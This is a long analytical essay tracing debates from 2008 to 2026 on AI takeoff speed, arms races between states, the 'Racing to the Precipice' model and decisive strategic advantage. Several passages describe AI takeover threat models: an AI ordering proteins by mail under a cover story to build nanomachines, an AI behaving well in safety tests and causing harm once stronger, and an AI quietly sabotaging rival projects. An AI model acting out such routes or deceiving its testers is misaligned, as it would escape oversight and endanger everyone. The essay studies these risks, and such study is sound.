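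Yudkowsky objected instead that the model treats machines only as cheap substitutes for human workers, never as faster or smarter ones. He thought better minds would matter far more than additional minds. Hanson replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky quotes, that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean claiming that it is negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission would always bias the estimate downwards.

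A dispute about method underlay the debate. Hanson distrusted new theories devised for a distant, unfamiliar case and preferred concepts that researchers had tested on familiar ones. In June 2008 he used earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those from farming and industry, to estimate that the next would leave the economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky asked him whether chips would have improved on the same schedule if the computers of 1970 had been able to run human-level researchers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later reply, also questions whether past growth eras can say much about the next one. Yudkowsky's question exposes a weakness in relying on past trends, since human researchers produced all of them. It does not supply a better number, and he admitted that his own predictions were only qualitative.

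### Whether a lead grows or leaks away

Two comparisons in the 2013 paper illustrate how step 3 depends on whether those who are behind can copy the leader's advances. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for Australia's, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees fell further behind as our ancestors improved because they had no way to import human genes.

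Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be more like species. In 2008, their programs were so different that they could hardly share anything they had learned. Even two copies of one program, if each learned separately what an apple is, might store the idea in forms the other could not read. Developers shared raw data and a few algorithms, but each program did its own learning, so he expected an AI's improvements to its own code to stay within its project. Hanson expected shared standards and leaks to spread improvements between projects. He argued that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life had, mainly because information had become harder to contain.

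Yudkowsky's other reason was that nobody could copy a discovery in time if its owner needed only a week to exploit it. This argument holds even if every technique eventually leaks, but it makes step 3 depend on an extreme version of step 2. In a takeoff lasting several years, speed would protect the leader much less.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Hanson. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began publishing their code, and he now found a distributed intelligence explosion "not completely unthinkable". He still thought it could leave people behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

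### Taking over the world

Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, would take over the world by underselling everyone. Yudkowsky imagined a more literal takeover, in which an AI would email DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular machines that could make almost anything.

Hanson answered that it "might take more than a few mail-order proteins" to do this. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are already general-purpose molecular factories, and that a clever AI could invent a cover story for its orders. Hanson then pointed out that this assumed a week-old computer would know how to build a tiny manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had shown that a route might exist, but he had only assumed that the AI was already superintelligent and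 so could follow it, which is also the weak point of step 4.

In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI itself wins, so its builder gains nothing without solving what he called the problem of Friendly AI, giving an AI goals that are reliably good for people. He still saw a reason to want a particular project to be first. If conditions were finely balanced between a local and a distributed intelligence explosion, a "nice" project with enough money, computers and talented researchers might pull ahead and take control. He also warned that such a project would have to check each change its AI made to itself, which would slow it down against less careful rivals.

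Most of the later case for racing already appears here, but without governments. Hanson instead advised anyone who feared a single dominant winner to encourage whatever narrows the gap between competitors, including shared standards and leaks. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that it is usually better to wait until a problem takes substantial form, because more resources will then be available to deal with it.

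### How deep learning fits

The AI of the 2020s came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Neither man had described it well. Hanson was right that an AI needs to know a great deal, but the knowledge came from raw text, not from hand-written entries like Cyc's. Yudkowsky was right that human-like skill in one field would tend to come with skill in many others. A single language model can write code, translate and discuss biology, whereas Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a market of specialised AIs that trade skills.

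Yudkowsky has so far been badly wrong about hardware. In 2008 he suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human one, but the leading models of 2026 depend on enormous data centres. He also considered a scenario in which researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, with vast hardware and little self-modification. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree, but it fairly describes the years up to about 2025.

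Predicting protein structure is another example. Yudkowsky expected an AI to solve this problem during its rise to superintelligence, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved it for single proteins in 2020 without an intelligence explosion.

The evidence on step 3 also supports Hanson. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and their competitors adopted it. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all building models at or near the frontier, and as of May open models were only a few months behind. But the gains have not spread as evenly as in Hanson's model, since few organisations can afford to train a leading system. His 1998 paper also cited a median projection, with large uncertainties, that economic output would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, but this had not happened by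 late 2026.

This evidence comes mostly from a period when people did the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky expected the real jump in progress to come when an AI could do AI research as well as its designers. Even at Anthropic, AI working with little supervision was doing only a minority of the research in August 2026, so his central prediction was only beginning to be tested.

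## The first arms-race versions, 2009–2013

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, brought governments into the argument in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI until people could be sure it was safe. Singularity enthusiasts replied that regulation was hopeless because countries compete, and they sometimes cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how machines that design their own successors differ from nuclear weapons.

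Mark Gubrud had already written about arms races in both nanotechnology and AI in a 1997 essay, which *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik 2013) recommends. Shulman asked how an intelligence explosion in particular would affect arms control. By the end of 2013, in a few short papers, a footnote and one popular book, he and a few others had worked out most of the case that Washington would hear in the 2020s: a government crash project, the disarming of nuclear rivals, preventive strikes, and treaties that nobody can verify.

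### From months to decades

Shulman and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong set out the military reasoning in 2011, in an abstract for a collection of essays on the singularity. They thought the real danger was a huge increase in the speed at which one side develops new technology of every kind. They did not expect armed drones to upset the balance of power, because a country with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, and can deter an attack if some of those are nuclear.

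A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use that AI to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind would then be many generations of technology behind, until they had intelligence explosions of their own. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, though they did not say how likely that was.

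They gave no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose one state automates its research three months before another, and its research then runs ten times faster. In those three months the leader makes thirty months of ordinary progress, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader began, so the leader's advantage grows from three months of progress to thirty. If the rival's research then speeds up tenfold too, it stays thirty months of progress behind, though it reaches each discovery only three months after the leader.

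The gap is the lead multiplied by the speedup, and several things can shrink it:

- **A smaller speedup.** If research runs three times faster instead of ten, the gap is nine months.
- **Theft.** Suppose spies copy the leader's system after one month. The leader has gained ten months of progress by then and the rival one, so the gap peaks at twelve months. It closes at once if the rival has enough chips to run what it stole.
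- **Diffusion.** Suppose published papers and departing employees let the rival advance at half the leader's pace. It makes up its three-month deficit in 18 days, when the leader is six months ahead, and can then start an explosion of its own.

Even thirty months may not be enough. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and still lost its monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong noted that keeping it would have taken a great deal of money and many lives, and they expected that securing a monopoly through an intelligence explosion would take much less of both. To do so, the leader would probably need a lead worth decades. With a hundredfold speedup, a three-month lead would be worth 25 years, and with a tenfold speedup, a two-year lead would be worth 20. The case for disarmament therefore depends on either a very fast explosion or a long head start.

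Shulman and Armstrong's evidence that long head starts happen also came from nuclear history. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the two quickest followers both had help, the Soviet Union from spies and Britain from its part in the Manhattan Project. This suggests that leads can last for years even when secrets leak. Leads in AI have been shorter so far, with open models trailing the best closed ones by only a few months. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that every month of lead would matter.

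A lead in research also takes time to become a lead in weapons, because someone has to build and test the new designs, and faster research does not speed up factories by the same amount. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a wonder weapon, but warns that the comparison with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how soon its effects would be felt. Delaney is more sceptical about disarmament, because governments can keep nuclear command systems off networks, and even a swarm of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers might leave dozens of warheads working.

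Even so, the fear is not irrational, because a state that distrusts its rival would not want its survival to depend on factories being slow. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, perhaps as a totalitarian state. They therefore thought governments would push AI research hard and insist on controlling any system that could start an explosion. Tomasik predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate the work from a company such as Google, which had not happened by late 2026.

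### Accidents and treaties

An AI race could also kill people before anyone used the technology as a weapon. Some Manhattan Project scientists had wondered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, but a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong argued that because the risk looked so small, the episode is weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious chance of catastrophe.

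They thought AI would force that choice. An AI might behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it had improved itself. They thought a careful, centralised effort with plenty of time could very probably avoid such risks, but a race would not allow that time. For example, using more computing power to run AIs faster or in more copies would speed up research, but people could no longer supervise the work in detail. The winner would get most of the benefit, while an accident would threaten everyone.

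A race also favours governments that underestimate the danger. Suppose five governments honestly estimate the risk of a project at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the true risk is 20 percent. The government with the 5 percent estimate is the most willing to go ahead, so it may well finish first because of an optimistic mistake, even if no government is reckless.

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that a treaty on AI would be worth more than a treaty on nuclear weapons. They reasoned that one more country with the bomb is not an overwhelming threat, because deterrence is fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. But merely building an AI that can start an intelligence explosion would endanger every other state, either through an accident or the builder's military dominance.

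But they also expected an AI treaty to be harder to get and enforce. AI brings enormous benefits before it becomes dangerous, and few governments would give those up because of a distant and unfamiliar risk. A bomb project needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member state. Sanctions would also be less useful than against a state that secretly builds a bomb, because a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

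The record of arms control is discouraging. Tomasik quotes a 1986 assessment by Ted Greenwood that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and was able to make. He also quotes John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that a global ban on AI-driven weapons would meet the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. But Greenwood's finding comes from weapons that a country could develop without much risk of destroying itself. If leaders came to believe that AI carried that risk, they would have a motive for restraint that was missing in the older cases.

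Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that Shulman argued in his 2009 paper that the unprecedented threat to stability might lead governments to cooperate more than usual. They contrast this with Gubrud's view that automation would make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. Both effects could be real, since governments that need each other less might still cooperate to protect themselves from each other's deadly accidents.

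Shulman also hoped that AI could help police AI. Early systems could sift the results of mass surveillance for signs of secret projects. In another paper he suggested machine inspectors with unlimited access to a country's secrets but no ability to report anything except treaty violations. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, and if they knew how to build an AI that reliably did only what they had agreed, they would already have solved much of the safety problem. The 2011 abstract has a cruder alternative, in which some powers gain a decisive advantage from early AI and use it to impose safety rules on everyone, though rivals who expected this would have one more reason to race.

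The claim that AI projects are easy to hide has held up worst. Sotala and Yampolskiy already suspected that cutting-edge research would need investments large enough for others to detect, and the data centres of the 2020s proved them right. An inspector can find a building that uses as much power as a city far more easily than twenty programmers in an office, though it is still hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

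### West Point and a fictional president

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that active prevention might stop an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, he described discussing the subject with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point. Someone asked whether the US military or another part of the government might try to prevent the development of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first.

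Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once the consequences became clear, since Washington would see Chinese AI as far more dangerous than its own. The footnote is weak evidence about American policy because it recalls a conversation without giving names or numbers. It is better evidence that the argument comes naturally to people who think about security professionally. The group's reasoning applies only if the United States stops alone, and it leaves out both a joint agreement to stop and an attack on the foreign project. It also assumes that an American superintelligence would obey Americans.

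The economist James Miller imagined the attack in *Singularity Rising* (2012), through a set of speeches in which an American president gives orders to his generals. He later quoted three of the speeches in an online discussion of Tomasik's essay. In one, the Chinese project to build a self-improving AI has only twenty software engineers, so the CIA has little hope of infiltrating it. The president considers letting each country monitor the other, but realises that both would set up a fake project for the inspectors and carry on in secret, so he orders his own team to hurry.

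In another scenario, the Chinese are a few months ahead, and their project is large enough for American spies to find, so the president orders his generals to bomb it. Retaliation would not stop his own researchers, who work on submarines that China cannot detect. He will also promise the Chinese excellent treatment after the singularity if they do not strike back. Whether the president races or attacks depends mainly on whether he can find the rival project, so the enormous data centres that make AI easier to inspect also expose it to bombing. A later proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, tries to base deterrence on the same vulnerability.

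Miller's most extreme president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. His spies say the Chinese are about to switch on their AI, and his experts give it a 20 percent chance of wiping out mankind. Nobody can find the project, so he sees no way to stop it except to kill almost everyone in the country. China will retaliate with hydrogen bombs and biological weapons, and the fallout and disease will eventually kill all the survivors unless a friendly American AI cleans them up. The president is 90 percent confident of having such an AI within 15 years, and he decides it is his moral duty to start the war.

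The president's case is weaker than he thinks, even on his own numbers. He kills more than a billion people to cut the chance of human extinction from 20 percent to perhaps 10 percent, and that doesn't count any chance that the American AI also goes wrong. He also relies on spies who can tell him how close the Chinese project is to completion but not where it is. The most plausible part of the scene is the phone call beforehand, in which the president warns the Chinese premier about the danger. The premier denies having a project and probably assumes the warning is a trick. The president admits he would have been willing to lie, so even a true warning is useless because the premier can't distinguish it from a false one.

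Miller compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Tomasik replied that countries usually play such games repeatedly, so they can punish cheating in the next round. They could also change the rewards, for example by paying each other to keep an agreement. This works while governments are still deciding how fast to go, but it gives no protection at the end of the race if the winner becomes too strong for anyone to punish.

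### Racing to the precipice

How much safety would competitors give up to win? Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of this, and it appeared two years later with Bostrom as a third author. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between n teams, each trying to build the first AI. Three other quantities matter:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
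- Safety, s, is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ, the maximum skill level, is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

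The model finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

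s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity between the five teams cuts that chance to 20 percent.

The result changes when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because any more care would give the second team a reason to take more risks and overtake it.

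In an example with maximum enmity and μ = 2, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.75 and wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead of 1.2, the stronger team could choose complete safety even with full knowledge.

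Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster with two teams is as follows.

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

The first column matches the paper's best-known claim, that danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The second column shows that this claim is too strong, because when enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more, teams that know every team's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper but not in the abstract or conclusion. In the model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either alternative.

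This result conflicts less than it seems to with arms control, which depends on countries knowing what their rivals are doing. The model has no treaties, so its teams can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take. Under an agreement, which the paper suggests as a way out of the equilibrium, they could also use it to check that nobody was cheating. But inspections without an agreed limit on what each side may build could make matters worse, by showing two rivals that they are almost level.

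The model also assumes most of what makes the race dangerous. It assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful. The paper cites Good and Chalmers for this, although neither had shown that the AI's owner would dominate everyone else. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. Finally, a team in the model can always achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, whereas in reality perhaps nobody knows how to achieve it at any speed.

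The model also contains nothing specific to states. The teams could equally be companies, and the model gives them no way to spy on each other, steal, or drop bombs. The algebra shows only that if the prize is this large and caution slows a team this much, rational competitors can end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Whether governments are in such a race depends on the earlier steps of the recursion argument, which the model does not test.

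### Whether to mention it

Writers were soon treating those steps as settled. Tomasik stated in a December 2013 essay that whoever built the first AI could take over the world, and gave no argument for it. He worried more about whether to discuss the subject in public. A friend had warned him that governments might start an AI arms race sooner if they heard about one, and he consulted people privately before posting the essay.

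He decided that the risk was small. Films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar, and governments could not design ways to verify a treaty on a technology they did not understand. He also thought that governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. One commenter doubted that governments would notice at all, since most of them were "still in the process of noticing the internet".

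## Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and the takeoff-speed replies, 2014–2019

Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to think it was near, he expected the agencies to start watching researchers, and governments to nationalise any project on their soil that seemed close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project by theft, bribery or conquest, and might destroy one it could not acquire.

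Miller's fictional presidents had already gone that far. Bostrom added a vocabulary that later writers adopted, and an argument linking the speed of AI progress to the chance that one project would dominate the world. The most useful replies of the next five years were about that link.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff begins when a machine matches the general ability of an ordinary adult in a developed country and ends when it far exceeds the combined ability of all humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. During a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them. During a moderate one, they would have to rely on the institutions they already had. A fast one might be over before anyone noticed anything unusual.

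To work out which is likeliest, Bostrom wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative", since nobody has agreed on units for any of the three terms.

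Bostrom thought recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, could well be low once a machine reached human level. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Its owner could also rent more computers and run more copies. Modern language models have less room for either jump, because developers have already trained them on much of the internet, in enormous data centres, before they match people at most kinds of work. Bostrom foresaw part of this difficulty, noting that nobody could cheaply scale up the first such machine if it needed expensive supercomputers.

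The effort that goes into improving an AI system, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. His crossover is the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, most of the effort comes from the system, which earlier improvements have made more capable.

In his example, outside effort is constant and doubles the system's ability every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computing. With I for the system's intelligence and c for the outside effort, growth once the system joins in is

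dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c, so the total effort is twice what it was. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system is a thousand times as capable just before the end of month 18, when the equation reaches infinity.

Most of this speed comes from Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance is 1/I, which means that the system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. The same effort then always brings the same percentage gain, as in Solomonoff's equations of 1985. If recalcitrance instead stays level after the crossover, the next doubling takes 10.5 months and the thousandfold gain takes more than 13 years, so a crossover does not guarantee an explosion. Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but he did not rule it out.

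### How far ahead the leader would be

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let its holder dominate the world completely, whether or not the holder ever did so. The definition doesn't specify how the holder would gain this advantage and includes neither self-improvement nor speed, so he needed a separate argument to connect it with an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual time lag between rivals. He estimated how long the second superpower took to catch up with the first in six Cold War technologies.

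| Technology | Leader | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

All these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects would be very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and that several would very probably go through a slow one together. Either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

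Six cases from a single rivalry are limited evidence. The three long gaps are for bombs and warheads, and the three short ones are for rockets. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer match for AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, but academics did not publish them until 1976 and 1978. This suggests that a government can keep a valuable idea to itself for years, at least when few people work on it. The AI leads of 2026 are a few months long, which is closer to the rocket gaps.

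Bostrom thought a six-month lead could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage even if the takeoff is not fast, an argument that anticipates much of the later debate. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at the end of month 12, when the rival is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The rival is only six months behind, but the leader has made all of its post-crossover progress in those six months.

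The example works only if the rival learns nothing from the leader in the meantime. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually helps those behind, but a project too far behind might be unable to use discoveries that depend on more advanced technology. He added that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. That point applies to a project that machines run, but the companies of 2026 still employed thousands of people who could change jobs.

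### The bomb as a precedent

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. Bostrom thought the country might have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, and described two ways it could have made its monopoly permanent.

While it had a nuclear monopoly, the United States could have built a large arsenal and threatened a first strike on the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, and von Neumann both argued for this kind of preventive war or the threat of it. The other option was to trade the monopoly for a strong international government. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of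 the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

Bostrom found the same mistrust in an episode forty years later. At the Reykjavík summit of 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences he hoped to build. Mikhail Gorbachev said he did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

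If either plan had worked, it would have produced what Bostrom calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and enforced a few rules. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. A singleton could end arms races, but if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. He already imagined in this note that an agency could get a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, and his scenario did not require the AI to improve itself explosively.

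The American nuclear monopoly may never have been decisive. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. One participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge area, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and argued that losing a few more cities to atomic bombs might only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If so, even sole possession of the most powerful weapon yet built did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, at least while its stockpile was small.

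Bostrom explained American restraint mainly by the harm conquest would have caused, which he called almost unthinkably large. A country with a big enough lead might avoid that harm. He imagined one that could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, killing nobody and damaging almost nothing. Most governments would find that much more tempting than nuclear war, but the example assumes the overwhelming military superiority that step 4 is supposed to establish.

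Bostrom's other reasons for restraint apply more to people than to machines. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of becoming ten times as large. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five. An AI might have neither concern. Bostrom therefore made a stronger case that a superintelligent machine would use a decisive advantage than that a government would, although the later policy argument is mostly about governments.

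Military writing has made some use of Bostrom's singleton. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, warns that an AI singleton could end war, or start a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those trying to build one. He thinks such machines are decades if not centuries away, but complains that the armed forces have not seriously debated them. His warning stretches Bostrom's term, because a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a country that still has to fight its rivals does not have one. Zweibelson is describing a race for a decisive advantage that nobody has yet won.

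### Christiano's slow takeoff

In the same 2014 discussion, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that even if AI made a project with a billion-dollar budget 10,000 times as productive, the project would account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought others would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm would be to steal everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

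In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be less sudden than Bostrom had suggested in 2014. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At today's rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than 20 years.

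"Slow" is therefore a misleading word. AI Impacts lists Christiano's definition alongside Bostrom's, under which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate, and Bostrom had said that a moderate takeoff might or might not produce a single dominant project. Someone can accept everything Christiano says about speed and still, without contradiction, fear a decisive strategic advantage.

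Christiano's case rests on the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact. Weaker systems would then transform the world before powerful ones arrived, and whoever built the first really powerful AI would face rivals who already had something nearly as good. He similarly argued that a weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly, so the feedback from recursive self-improvement should build up gradually.

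The counterargument he took most seriously was the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have no science or industry. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will try to make every early AI as useful as they can. He added that an AI as far below AGI as chimpanzees are below humans would almost certainly be enough for a decisive advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018. It would give no such advantage when it was actually developed, because that depends on being far ahead of competitors, who by then would have similar systems.

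Yudkowsky rejected the second premise, arguing that a system can contain nearly all the necessary technology and still have almost none of the effect, like a nuclear pile an hour before it goes critical. Christiano himself had named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. One exception among many inventions is less reassuring for national security than for the economy as a whole, because writers most often model the danger of AI on nuclear weapons.

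World output is also a poor measure of military danger. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power in 1945 without visibly changing world economic growth, and an AI that could find every missile submarine might do the same. By late 2026 the economy was not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, so Christiano's prediction about the order of events remains open. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, although he had become the main heir to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate.

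### Sotala's other routes to power

Kaj Sotala explained in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016) that people care so much about takeoff speed because a hard takeoff would give an AI a decisive advantage in a very short time, so its builders would have to get its values right on the first try. He then looked for slower ways an AI could gain that advantage. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) listed four routes to it, including one in which people gradually hand over control to AIs because doing so is profitable.

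Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also dropped the requirement of superintelligence. He argued that an AI could take over the world with only the abilities needed to do so, which he called crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. It could be dangerous even if it were very bad at unrelated tasks, such as physics or poetry. How much skill it needs depends on its surroundings, since the same ability to design diseases is less of a threat to a world with good defences against them.

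One of his scenarios is entirely gradual. Google starts to follow an AI's advice on strategy. The advice is good, the company becomes richer and more influential, and eventually society can no longer stop it. The AI also writes code that quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. The scenario requires governments to stay passive for a long time while a company outgrows them.

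Sotala also argued that an AI might not wait for a decisive advantage. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Each has to worry that the other will move first, so either might attack early with a poor chance of success. The same pressure could act on two governments. He introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for such cases, meaning an advantage large enough to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people.

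This lower threshold is sensible for someone who wants to prevent disasters, but it doesn't support the recursion argument. For decades, the largest nuclear powers have been able to kill ten million people, and none of them rules the world. Sotala's crucial capabilities are more relevant, because a state could perhaps disarm its rivals with an AI that excelled only at breaking into computers or tracking submarines. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a later paper that credits Sotala, turns this into a plan by exploring how someone might win a decisive advantage with limited AI and then use it to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would prevent the intelligence explosion.

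### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted Christiano's picture of the future, which he summarised as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over the world, though he did not expect a human group to do so. He feared that an AI with bad goals might take control of the leading project, and hoped that a project with a safe AI would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

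Kokotajlo applied the Elo system for rating chess players to military history. In that system, a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. More generally, he thought an industrial-age great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, a lead that technology projects quite often have.

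He acknowledged that he was not a historian, and the conversion from decades to months is fragile because it requires factories, shipyards and military training to speed up along with research. If they lag, a country might have designs 30 years ahead of its rivals' but hardly any weapons built from them.

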